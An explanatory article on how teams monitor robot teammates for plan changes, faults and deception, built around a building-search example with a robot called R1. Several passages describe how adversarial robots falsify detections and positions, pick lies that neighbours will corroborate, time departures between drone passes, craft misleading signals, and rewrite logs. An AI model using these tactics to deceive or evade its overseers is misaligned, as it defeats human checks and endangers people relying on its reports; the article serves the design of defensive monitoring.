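# Recognising activity, plan changes, exceptions and deception in human-robot teams

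## What a teammate has to detect

A human-robot team is a group of people and robots that depend on one another's work to reach a common goal. Researchers have proposed such teams for tasks including disaster search, ship maintenance and reconnaissance flights. Each member has to track what the others are doing, whether they are still following the plan, whether something has gone wrong, and whether their reports are true. The observer is the member that does this tracking, and may be a person, a robot or a separate monitoring program. The observed teammate is the member being tracked.

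Suppose a team of five is searching a damaged building. Two ground robots, R1 and R2, each have a corridor to search. A drone flies through the larger spaces and relays its camera footage. An operator outside follows all three machines on a screen, and a rescuer inside enters the rooms that the robots have reported safe. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, Laird, Ranganath and Gershman's account of a 2019 meeting sponsored by the US Department of Defense, describes a similar setting in which drones look for survivors while other machines move rubble and carry the wounded. Ten minutes into the search, the drone's camera shows R1 leaving its corridor through a side door.

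The operator now has one fact, and at least four explanations fit it.

| Explanation | What R1 might be doing | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activity, misread | Going round a fallen beam, with the corridor search still under way | Nothing, beyond noting the detour |
| Plan change | Following a voice from behind the side door | Accept or refuse the new goal, and give the rest of the corridor to R2 |
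| Exception | Drifting, because dust has blinded its position sensor | Stop R1, send help, and treat its recent map as unreliable |
| Deception | Heading elsewhere while it reports that it is still in the corridor and that the corridor is clear | Hold the rescuer back, cut R1 off from the shared map, and recheck everything it has reported |

The right response to one explanation can do harm if another is true. If the operator mistakes a blinded sensor for deception, the team throws away good reports and abandons a robot that needed a restart. If the operator mistakes deception for a detour, the rescuer walks into a room that nobody has checked. It is easy to notice that R1 has left but hard to tell which explanation is correct, and the camera image alone is rarely enough.

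### Why R1's departure matters to the others

R1's detour would matter much less if nobody's work depended on it. Organisational researchers define a team as two or more people who share at least one goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other's tasks. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, apply this idea to groups that include machines. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, also treat interdependence as one thing that separates a team from a person using a tool, and they borrow four levels of it from psychology. In pooled work, members contribute separately to one result. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. In reciprocal work, two members pass work back and forth, and in intensive work, everyone acts as a unit.

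The search team combines these kinds of dependence. R1 and R2 pool their corridor searches, so if R1 wanders off, the team covers less floor but R2's work is unaffected. The rescuer depends on R1 sequentially because she enters rooms based on its reports, so the same detour can put her in danger. A good starting point for deciding what to monitor is who acts on whose output.

Researchers use the word "team" loosely, which affects how widely their findings apply. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team. Of 252 papers, they discarded 111 that used the term for any system with a person and an AI and didn't describe the set-up further. In one study they cite, a person and a face-recognition system decide whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. A result about how well people catch errors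 in the face-recognition task may not hold for a rescuer inside a damaged building.

Members who depend on each other also need some common understanding of the work, which psychologists call a shared mental model. It covers the equipment, the task, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and who does what for whom, and it lets each member predict what the others will do. This knowledge is only partly shared, as it should be. Lyons and colleagues point out that if every member held every piece of information, the team would waste computing power and bandwidth and would have little reason to keep separate members. R2 needs to know which corridor R1 has and roughly when R1 will finish, but not the temperature of R1's wheel motors.

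A departure can only be defined against that common picture. When the drone's image shows R1 going through a door, this matters only because R1 was expected to stay in the corridor. The reference plan is the written part of that expectation. It records what each teammate should do, by when and within what limits, and it can become outdated. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe how plans and notes persist in long-running work with AI agents after the situation has changed. Their evidence comes from two small team studies and their own project, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but the same problem can easily arise in human-robot teams. If the operator tells R1 by radio to look behind side doors and nobody updates the plan, the drone will flag a departure when R1 follows that order.

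### Who watches whom

In the familiar case, a person monitors a machine, and the person's own habits make this harder. Laird and colleagues note that people ascribe complex, human-like intentions to machines, and even to shapes moving on a screen, on very little evidence, and then expect too much of the machines. A robot that needs constant checking also adds to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

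A machine also has to recognise what its human teammates are doing. If the rescuer stops moving, R2, or a program that reads her radio and motion sensor, has to determine whether she has found somebody, is resting or is hurt. Another person would use subtle cues, such as a change of gaze or tone of voice, but Laird and colleagues doubt that a machine with noisy, incomplete sensing can infer intentions from perception alone. Research has tended to neglect this problem. Lyons and colleagues found little work on algorithms that recognise a person's errors so that a robot can step in, and Lindley and colleagues observe that tools for explaining AI often inform the person about the machine without giving the machine a model of the person.

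Machines can also monitor each other. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each robot broadcasts its position and the objects it has detected. A central program works out from positions and viewing angles which robots should have been able to see each object, then records which of them confirmed it and which failed to report it. A trained neural network uses these agreements and contradictions to score each robot and each object, and the program accumulates the scores over time. The method needs no prior reason to trust any particular robot, but it does need overlapping views. It would have nothing to compare for R1 and R2, alone in their separate corridors, until the drone flew past.

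### Activity, plan changes and exceptions

Activity is what a teammate is doing now, such as carrying, searching or waiting. Misreading it often means seeing a problem where there is none. This mistake is easy to make with machines that learned their behaviour. Lyons and colleagues describe software-controlled spacecraft, in a cooperative game called Team Space Fortress, that learned to spin as they flew. The spinning made no sense to people but did not harm cooperation with the human player who did the shooting, so an alarm for odd movement would have raised constant false alarms.

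A plan change is a switch to another goal, or to another way of reaching the same goal, whether or not it is announced. R1 changes its goal if it stops searching the corridor to follow a voice, but only its route if it goes round to search the corridor from the far end. To notice either change, the observer has to infer the goal and the intended steps from the actions it can see, which researchers call plan recognition. Good teammates make this easier by reporting to each other, and Laird and colleagues expect a member to tell the others when it cannot finish a task or when it finishes early and is free to help. But silence is weak evidence of bad faith, since R1 may have lost its radio link behind a concrete wall.

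An exception is a fault, a stall or a situation that the reference plan did not provide for, with no intent to mislead. Examples include a jammed wheel and a collapsed floor. Exceptions and plan changes often occur together, as when R1 takes another route because the floor has collapsed. In such cases, a monitor that gives each event only one label will miss either the exception or the plan change.

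Deception is behaviour or communication chosen to make a teammate believe something false. It can accompany any activity, plan change or exception. R1 can break down but report steady progress, or change its goal and hide the change. The observer therefore has to establish what R1 is doing and, separately, whether R1's account of it is true.

### False reports, errors and concealed capabilities

If R1 reports that a room is empty when there is a casualty in it, the report is false but may not be deceptive. Wang and colleagues simulate both possibilities. An honest robot's detector sometimes misses a real object or detects one that isn't there. An adversarial robot receives the same imperfect readings, then deletes some true detections or adds invented objects before it broadcasts. A teammate therefore can't tell from one missing casualty whether the robot is honest or adversarial.

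Over many reports, a teammate can distinguish lies from sensor faults, because a faulty sensor's errors don't depend on which neighbours are observing the same thing. The more capable attacker in the simulation counts how many neighbours would support or contradict each possible lie, favours the lies with the most support and the least contradiction, and limits how many it tells per step to stay inconspicuous.

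Wang and colleagues assume that even the adversarial robots broadcast their true positions. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) drops that assumption. Its adversary misreports its location before a central planner assigns tasks, ignores the tasks it receives, and may coordinate its false positions with other adversaries. This is almost exactly what R1 would be doing if its departure were deceptive. To detect that, the operator needs a position fix that does not come from R1, such as one from the drone's camera.

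A concealed capability is harder to detect because it need not involve a false statement. R1 might carry a microphone that nobody on the team knows about and still send only accurate reports about the building. An observer who checked those reports against the building would find nothing wrong.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about. External state deception concerns the world, as when R1 reports on a room it never entered. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has, such as the microphone. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks, as when R1 calls out "I'm listening" to survivors although it cannot hear.

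Researchers disagree about whether feigned states count as deception. Danaher thinks they usually do not. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so a signal misleads only when it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's review of 16 studies of human-robot interaction, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, merges the hidden and superficial types, following Sætra's objection that people infer hidden states from visible ones. For a rescue team, this philosophical dispute matters less than the practical concern, raised in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), that a feigned capacity can lead people to overestimate a robot and trust it too much. A rescuer who believes that R1 would hear a cry may stop listening for one herself.

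In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge the three types of deception. They gave each of 507 people recruited online one of three short stories, and kept 498 responses after removing incomplete or irrelevant ones. In the story with a false claim about the world, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband, dead for three years, will be home soon. In the hidden-capability story, a cleaning robot in a rented holiday house secretly films the guest. In the feigned-state story, a robot in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore.

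Participants rated the secret filming the most deceptive, at 78.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 62.4 for the lie to the patient about the husband and 60.4 for the feigned soreness. Approval, on a scale from −100 to 100, varied much more. The filming scored −74.6, the soreness −39.3 and the lie +22.7. People evidently judge whether a robot deceived separately from whether it should have. The study is clearly a weak test of deception types because each type had only one story, and the stories also differed in motive, such as kindness in one and surveillance in another. Readers learned from the stories what the robot was really doing, so the ratings measure disapproval and not whether anyone would have noticed the deception.

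### When deception pays, and for whom

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin studied deception from the deceiver's side by building robots that mislead. They adopted a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and spelled out the steps it implies. The deceiver selects and transmits a false signal, and the target receives it, interprets it and acts differently as a result. This definition is broader than the one used here because it includes a grasshopper whose colouring evolved to look like moss.

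In Wagner and Arkin's example, a robot hides in the left one of three corridors and leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre one. They represent such situations as a table of payoffs. In a version with two corridors, the searcher gains 10 by looking left, where the robot is, and loses 10 by looking right. The robot wants the searcher to act on a false table, so it swaps the two payoffs by subtracting 20 from the one for left and adding 20 to the one for right. It then chooses from its available tracks, sounds and heat signatures the signal it expects to bring the searcher's beliefs closest to the false table. In their three-corridor model, the searcher has a 93% chance of going to the right-hand corridor when all three signals point there. The robot has to know its target, however, because tracks have no effect on a searcher without a camera.

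For somebody designing a monitor, Wagner and Arkin's rule for when to deceive is more useful than their method. They say a situation warrants deception when the deceiver's results depend heavily on what the target does and the two have conflicting interests. They score each condition. For agreement of interests, a standard cooperative game scores 1.0, which does not meet the condition of conflicting interests, and a competitive game scores −1.0, which does. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1% met both conditions, and simulated robots that deceived in those cases earned significantly more overall. The percentage depends on cut-offs that the designers choose and on situations with no real robot or person in them, so it is weak evidence about any actual team. The two conditions are more reliable, and they explain Wagner and Arkin's remark that teammates rarely deceive each other.

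A team meets the dependence condition by definition, so it relies on the absence of conflict for protection. The observer should therefore ask where a conflict could come from. One source is a badly chosen objective. If R1's software is scored on the floor area it *reports* as searched, R1 can raise its score by over-reporting, regardless of the mission briefing. Another source is an outsider who takes control of R1.

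A compromised teammate is one that an outside party has taken over or influenced against the team. It may be a person, such as an operator under threat, or a robot, which need not intend anything. Esposito and colleagues hold that a robot cannot technically deceive and can only be "an instrument of deception", for which people are responsible. Danaher allows that the purpose behind a false signal may be the robot's or a third party's, and recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. On either view, R1's false reports deceive the rescuer, because the attacker chose them for their effect on her. Participants in the study by Rosero and colleagues reasoned similarly about the secret filming. When asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 who read that story named the owner or manager of the house.

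A check for deceptive intent in R1's planning software may find none, since the planner can be working correctly on position data that an attacker has falsified. A takeover is also plausible. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE RAS) reported a wireless flaw that gave attackers complete control of several commercial robots and could spread from one robot to the next. If R1 and R2 share such a flaw, R2's agreement with R1 is no longer independent evidence, and the operator, who may well miss the attack, loses a way to check R1.

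### Four measures of a monitor

The detection rate is the share of real events of a given kind that raise an alarm, such as the share of R1's position misreports that the operator is alerted to. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and it means little unless we know what counts as one case. One false alarm per hundred search missions is excellent, but one per hundred position updates is far too high if updates arrive every second.

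Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is what the operator experiences. When real events are rare, precision can be poor even if the false alarm rate is low, because false alarms can still outnumber real ones.

Published figures often need translating into these terms. Under their strongest simulated attack, Wang and colleagues report 98.8% precision and 93.8% recall (another name for the detection rate) for robots. These figures measure how well the method identifies honest robots, so neither gives the share of attackers caught. Nearly 99% of the robots the method continued to trust were honest, and it continued to trust about 94% of the honest robots. An operator would call the other 6% false alarms.

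Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the alarm. A correct alarm about R1 is of little use to the rescuer once she is through the door. The start also needs defining, because an attacker may have controlled R1 long before it left the corridor, and a delay measured from its departure would leave out that time.

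## Making a teammate's plan and progress checkable

The drone's picture of R1 in a doorway helps the operator only if she can look up where R1 should be at minute ten and what it may do without asking. Someone has to write that plan before the search starts. "R1 searches the east corridor" doesn't have enough detail for her to tell whether R1 is late or lost, or whether a detour is permitted or a departure from the plan. A usable plan for R1 might look like this.

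| Step, in order | Time from start | Permitted area | Expected effect | What R1 may change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter the east corridor | 0–2 minutes | Entrance hall and corridor | The drone or R2 sees R1 pass the corridor door | Its path across the hall |
| 2. Search rooms 1 to 4 | 2–14 minutes | Corridor and the four rooms | A map and heat image of each room reach the operator within a minute of R1 leaving it | The order of the rooms, and detours inside the area |
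| 3. Report on the corridor | By minute 15 | Corridor | The operator and the rescuer both acknowledge the report | Nothing |
| 4. Return | 15–18 minutes | Corridor and entrance hall | R1 is visible at the entrance | Its speed and path |

The side door lies outside the area for step 2, so R1's exit departs from the plan whatever the reason. The plan also needs an emergency rule that lets R1 leave the area at once if it detects gas or a falling ceiling, provided it announces the move within ten seconds. Otherwise the operator will get an alarm even when R1 responds to an emergency as she would want.

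The expected effects deserve the most care. R1 can report "room 2 searched" from anywhere in the building, but the operator can compare a heat image of room 2 with the floor plan and the drone's later observations.

The plan should also record how one member's steps depend on another's. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a program that gave simulated helicopter pilots a general model of teamwork. Its designers could specify that a task needed every member's part, that any one member's part was enough, or that one part had to wait for another. In the search team, the floor counts as searched only if R1 and R2 both finish, and the rescuer's entry into room 2 depends on R1's report about that room. STEAM pilots could use these links to work out whether one member's failure made the whole task fail. Tambe's earlier pilots had only hand-written coordination rules. In one exercise,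 their orders assigned nobody to scout ahead, and the whole company waited at the holding point indefinitely.

STEAM pilots needed to know only whether a teammate intended to carry out its step, not how. That is enough for honest teammates to coordinate, but a monitor that must also catch false reports needs the step's times, areas and effects.

Changes to the plan need a procedure too. STEAM's routine for starting a joint task would work. The leader broadcasts the task, each member confirms in turn, and the leader repeats the message if confirmations don't arrive in time. Nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. An operator who radios R1 to look behind side doors would use the same routine to issue a new version of the plan, so the drone would have no departure from the plan to flag.

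### The duty to announce

A written plan is out of date as soon as one member learns something that the others don't know. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team, with a convoy, where they act as a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the convoy to show why good intentions aren't enough. Driver A leads driver B, who doesn't know the way home, and each intends to do their part as long as the other does. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on, breaking up the convoy even though neither driver has behaved badly.

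Their remedy is to define a joint commitment so that no member can drop it privately. Two members are jointly committed to a goal when:

- they mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it
- they mutually know that both want it
- each keeps at least a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

A member holds a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately found the goal achieved or impossible and is now committed to telling the others. The duty to announce follows from that commitment. When R1 finds that rubble has sealed the corridor, it stops trying to search the corridor but must still tell the others. Tambe's version also requires members to announce that a goal has become irrelevant, as when another crew has already cleared the floor.

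Levesque and colleagues hold that, in return, a member may not give up merely because it suspects that a teammate has, since the teammate will eventually say so. On this theory, R1's teammates take its silence to mean that it is still committed.

The theory assumes that members can always establish mutual belief, but a radio in a concrete building cannot guarantee this. An acknowledgement can be lost like any other message, and so can the acknowledgement of that acknowledgement. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that teams can act jointly without full common belief. They find a necessary and sufficient condition that ties each member's belief to the moment that member acts. For example, R2 needs to know that R1 has abandoned the corridor by the time R2 sets out to replace R1, but R2 doesn't need to learn this at the same instant as the operator.

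Messages also have a cost. STEAM therefore sends one only if

*p* × *M* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, *M* is the cost of the resulting confusion and *C* is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 5. If R1 finishes a room in full view of the drone, *p* might be 0.1 and *M* 20, which gives 2, so R1 stays quiet. If it finds the stairs gone, *p* might be 0.9 and *M* 100, which gives 90, so it reports at once. (STEAM itself used only rough values such as low, medium and high.)

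When R1 is unsure whether an event really ends the task, the test becomes

*d* × *p* × *M* > *C* + (1 − *d*) × *N*,

where *d* is the probability that it does and *N* is the nuisance of a false announcement. Say R1 hears what may be a voice and puts the chance that it must abandon the corridor at 0.3. With *N* at 40, the left side is 27 and the right side 33, so R1 doesn't announce that the search is off. STEAM has a weaker message for such cases, which warns of a threat to the task without ending it.

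Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six sets of conditions. The version that applied the rule completed its mission in all six. A version that always communicated also completed all six, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A version that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle position under normal conditions, because nobody sent a message that the others needed. These were software agents in a simulator, with penalties set by the designer, so the ratio won't carry over to robots, but a robot team that rarely communicates would probably fail in the same way.

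Selective messaging makes silence harder to interpret. If R1 is quiet, it may be working normally, it may have judged a message not worth sending, or it may have crashed. In one of Tambe's early exercises, a scout flew into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. AI agents that revise their own plans may also not announce the revisions. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that such agents may show a change of course only through subtle interface changes or partly visible reasoning.

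R1's software should be required to send a message whenever its goal changes, and a short "still on plan" report at fixed intervals. Levesque and colleagues expect something similar between people, who say "uh-huh" to keep a shared belief from fading. If R1 reports every 30 seconds over a radio that loses one message in ten at random, the chance of losing any given three reports in a row is one in a thousand. A 20-minute search has 40 reports, so an alarm triggered by three missing reports in a row would go off falsely in about 3% of searches. The figure would be higher behind concrete, where losses come in clusters.

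None of this detects a robot that reports "still on plan" when it is in the wrong room. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers no criteria for avoiding deception. Their definition is also awkward for monitoring, because no joint commitment exists if one party is suspicious of the other's goals.

### Displays of action, reasons and forecast

A display can show the operator R1's state continuously, whereas an announcement covers a single event. The situation-awareness-based transparency model is a common guide to what the display should contain. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three levels of information. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plans, level 2 its reasoning and constraints, and level 3 its predictions, including how uncertain they are. For R1, these might read "searching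 room 3", "skipped room 2 because the door is blocked" and "done in four minutes, if the floor holds".

The 2018 review describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three plus information about uncertainty. Questions during the task tested their understanding. They understood the robot's reasons better with all three levels than with two, and were better at predicting what it would do next. Display type had a modest effect on understanding, explaining roughly 6% of the variation in scores. Workload did not rise, and the uncertainty information brought no further gain.

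Better understanding is valuable mainly if it helps people reject a machine's mistakes. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a software agent that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles. Participants completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. They performed better with each increase in transparency, and their workload and response time did not increase. In a replication that the 2018 review also describes, performance rose again but people took longer to respond. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) also found that people used automated advice more accurately when transparency was greater. In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions. Letting people choose how much to see did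 not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did.

More detail can also reduce performance. In another experiment in the 2018 review, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. Giving the reason, such as dense fog ahead, made participants less complacent and better at choosing routes. When the agent also gave the age of the information, performance fell to about the same level as with no reasons. The reviewers suspect that people found the age hard to interpret. This is a problem for R1, where the age of a position fix matters a great deal. The screen should probably show the age in a form the operator can use directly, such as a circle on the map that grows until the next fix.

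A designer can test such a screen by pausing a rehearsal and asking the operator where R1 is relative to her, how it is moving and which room it will enter next. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) uses similar questions to compare displays in a search-and-rescue setting.

The agent's advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment went wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as a commander's intent. The agent gave an honest account, so participants could spot the mistake by comparing that account with what they knew. But if R1 lies about its position, even a good display will clearly show the false position and the reasons R1 gives for it.

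### Legible motion and explicable plans

R1 can also show its intentions through how it moves. Motion is legible if an observer can tell the robot's goal early in the movement. In their 2013 work on generating legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal at each moment, giving earlier moments more weight.

Suppose R1 approaches two neighbouring doors and means to take the left one. The score is a weighted average of the probability an observer gives the left door in each quarter of the approach, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the direct path, those probabilities might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, for a score of 0.59. If R1 swings left from the start, they might be 0.6, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.0, for a score of 0.79. Swinging left takes a little longer but gives the rescuer several seconds' more warning.

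Dragan, Bauman, Forlizzi and Srinivasa tested the idea in 2015 with people working alongside a robot arm. The teams worked more fluently when the robot moved legibly than when it moved as people would expect if they already knew its goal. Motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions harmed coordination. In a search team, legible motion helps only when someone is watching R1, and for most of the search nobody is. A monitor that compares R1's path with the shortest one may also flag a legible detour as a departure from the plan.

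Explicable planning starts from the opposite situation, in which people know the goal and want the steps to make sense. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot minimise

cost of its plan + α × distance from the plan people expect,

where α sets how much expectations matter. The robot can't read those expectations directly, so it learns them from examples. People go through plans one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it seems to serve none. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get one. If a rover drives towards a target and then turns back for no visible reason, the turn gets a blank.

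To test the method on a physical robot, Zhang and colleagues had it build towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, but only the robot could tell which, so its most efficient plan could look needlessly long. Thirteen people watched recordings of two plans for each of eight problems, one chosen only for efficiency and one chosen for explicability as well. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the most efficient ones, and rated the plans 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10 for how comprehensible they were. However, the researchers picked problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, and the participants only watched. The method seems to add few steps. In a separate simulation, plans chosen to be predictable averaged about 1.5 steps more than ordinary plans of about 23 steps.

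In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) applied the method to a simulated disaster search much like R1's. A person directs a remote robot from room to room using a floor plan drawn before the disaster. The robot can sense blocked passages that the person can't see, so its routes may look wrong. The explicable planner scored 0.820, against 0.672 for an ordinary planner and 0.811 for plans made by people. The evidence is thin because there were only four test problems, the two planners tied on two of them, and the scoring counted every human action as explicable. Zakershahrak and Zhang did not test whether explicable plans made the team work better.

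When R1 has found a blocked passage, it would often do better to mark it on everyone's map than to take a more familiar-looking route. R1's plan surprises the operator because the operator's floor plan is outdated, and correcting the map prevents that surprise for R2 and the rescuer as well. Explicable planning is worth the extra steps when R1 can't explain itself in time.

Both methods could make deception easier to detect, but also easier to carry out. If R1 normally moves as expected, a real departure stands out more. However, a planner with a good model of what people expect could use it to hide a detour, or to swing towards the left door while heading for the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest running their method in reverse so that military planners can produce plans that confuse an enemy.

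### Self-reports against independent sensing

R1 produces its own announcements and screen text, and it chooses how to move. These self-reports are easy to produce, and they are usually the only direct source of information about its goal, reasons and doubts. The drone can see R1 go through the side door but can't detect that R1 heard a voice. At a National Academies workshop on human-machine collaboration, Lin Padgham proposed a "teaming compact" in which people and machines would tell each other their capabilities, goals and intentions. Manuela Veloso observed that people may not need to monitor a robot at all if they can trust it to ask for help when necessary.

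That trust fails when the fault is in the part of R1 that should detect it. With dust on its position sensor, R1 will honestly but wrongly report that it is in the corridor. Honest reports can also be useless. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) consider an imaginary air traffic control assistant whose recommendations change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. They warn that a controller may then ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding. R1's status would also change too often if it switched between "on plan" and "off plan" at a single distance from its route. Setting the threshold for returning to "on plan" closer to the route than the threshold for switching to "off plan" prevents this.

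Independent sensing is not affected by R1's faults or lies, but it can miss things. Tambe's helicopter pilots could see when a teammate had been destroyed. His simulated footballers had no such obvious sign when a teammate botched a pass and often failed to recognise it, which is one reason they could use only 38% of STEAM's rules. Inferring an undeclared plan from a teammate's movement is even harder.

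The drone can also miss departures between passes. If it passes the corridor every five minutes, it has a 40% chance of catching a two-minute departure that starts at a random time. An attacker who controls R1 and knows the schedule can time the departure to fall between passes, which reduces the chance to zero. Irregular passes remove that advantage but don't raise the chance above 40%, and every pass takes the drone away from its own search.

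The choice should therefore depend on who acts on the claim. R1's own report is enough for its battery level or its reason for skipping a room, as long as an error would put nobody at risk. Before going in, the rescuer needs a second source for R1's position and for any report that a room is safe. Levesque and colleagues make a similar point about treaties, which usually depend on each side being able to verify what the other does. The team has to keep both kinds of record because exposing a lying machine also depends on comparing them.

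| Source | What to log | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reports | Goal, plan version, position with margin of error, reasons, forecast, faults | Whether any of it is true |
| R1's raw data | Wheel turns, camera and laser readings, motor current | Whether an attacker has altered it |
| The drone and R2 | Sightings of R1 with time, place and image, and the times when they looked and did not see it | Why R1 was there |
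| Radio network | When each message left and arrived, acknowledgements, signal strength | Whether the content is true |
| Operator's console | Commands, approved plan changes, and what the screen showed at the time | What she noticed |
| Rescuer's radio and motion sensor | Acknowledgements, room entries, long periods without movement | Why she stopped |

All of these need a common clock. If R1's clock runs 20 seconds behind the drone's, an honest robot will seem to be in two places at once.

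General rules on such records leave most of these choices to the designer. IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different audiences, including users and accident investigators. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

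The log also needs protection from tampering by the machines it describes. R1 should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and copies should go to a recorder that R1 doesn't control. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering the entry for minute ten invalidates the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls R1 could recompute the whole chain, so R1 should send its latest hash to the operator's recorder every few seconds. The operator can then use the saved hashes to prove that somebody rewrote the entry for minute ten, but not to detect a false position that R1 wrote there in the first place.

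## Recognising the current activity and the plan behind it

The logs give the operator R1's positions and camera images, but she still has to infer what R1 is doing and where it is heading. Activity recognition turns raw sensor readings into a label such as "driving" or "searching". Plan recognition infers the robot's plan from a sequence of those labels or of positions. Wrong labels can lead to a wrong inference about the plan, though less often than one might expect.

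### From sensor readings to activity labels

Most activity recognisers cut incoming data into short windows, often a second or a few seconds long. They reduce each window to a set of measurements, such as average signal strength, and a classifier trained on labelled examples picks the activity that fits best. With video, a neural network usually learns which measurements to use, and a second network labels every frame, which divides a long recording into steps.

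The same approach works for telemetry, the data a robot records about itself, and a few rules may be enough. If R1's wheels are turning and its laser shows the walls going past, it is driving. If the wheels are turning but the laser shows the walls staying in place, it is stuck. A monitor can also read the name of the current mode from R1's controller, but that name is a self-report and could be false. Wheel and laser data can expose a false report, provided nobody has altered them too.

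Recent tests of activity recognition have concentrated on people, who have no controller to read. R2 could use worn motion sensors to tell whether the rescuer is walking, crawling or lying still. Studies of such sensors often report accuracy near 99%, but much of that accuracy comes from how researchers divide their data. If they randomly assign short windows of sensor data to training and testing, the same people appear in both, and overlapping windows share measurements. Removing this overlap lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average, according to *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognisers that run on small devices.

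A classifier can perform far worse on people whose data it wasn't trained on. In *Why Personalization Matters*, Carminati, Braglia and colleagues (2026) fitted 11 people with an armband that senses muscle activity and movement. Each person made 53 movements ten times, including handing tools to a robot arm. When the data was split at random into training and test sets, the classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 81%. For people left out of training, the score was 20%. Making the windows of sensor data overlap by 90% raised the random-split score to 99% but didn't improve the score for new people.

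They also ran a smaller test with movements standing for six commands. The classifier recognised "give" 86% of the time in new people but "stop" only 34% of the time, which is alarming if the rescuer is working beside a moving robot. Recognition improves a lot with a little data from the new person. With at least seven samples of each of the 53 movements, the classifier recognised more than 65% of that person's signals. If R2 needs to tell apart only five of the rescuer's activities, it would need 35 short recordings before the search, which seems reasonable.

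Accuracy also varies from person to person, which an average doesn't show. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) reports tests on 16 activities in which accuracy for a new person ranged from 61.9% to 88.7%. The team has only one rescuer, and accuracy for her may be at the bottom of that range.

Camera-based recognition is also less reliable with new people, and even less reliable with new equipment and viewpoints. In *IMPACT*, Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) used four fixed cameras and one head-worn camera to film 13 people assembling and dismantling an angle grinder. In *Towards Generalizing Temporal Action Segmentation to Unseen Views*, Bahrami, Zatsarynna and colleagues (2025) tested recognisers on camera positions missing from the training data.

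| Test | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Armband, 53 movements (Carminati and colleagues) | 81% | New person: 20% |
| Angle grinder, one model (Wen and colleagues) | 73% | New person: 63%. New grinder model: 30%. Trained on fixed cameras, tested on the head camera: 37% |
| Toy vehicles (Bahrami and colleagues) | 50% | New fixed camera: 26%. Head camera: 17% |
| IKEA furniture (Bahrami and colleagues) | 71% | New fixed camera: 69% |

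The armband figures are F1 scores and the others are the share of video frames labelled correctly, so figures can only be safely compared within a row. The furniture result shows that a new viewpoint does not always cause a large drop in accuracy. That dataset has 33 kinds of action, compared with 202 for the toy vehicles, and attaching a table leg probably looks much the same from the side as from the front.

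The recogniser that performs best in familiar conditions may be the wrong one to buy. In Wen and colleagues' study, the F1 score of the model that led the ordinary test fell from 58% to 17% when the grinder changed, while another model's rose from 34% to 37%. All the filming took place at one workstation under controlled lighting, so the results don't show how far either model's score would fall in a dusty building.

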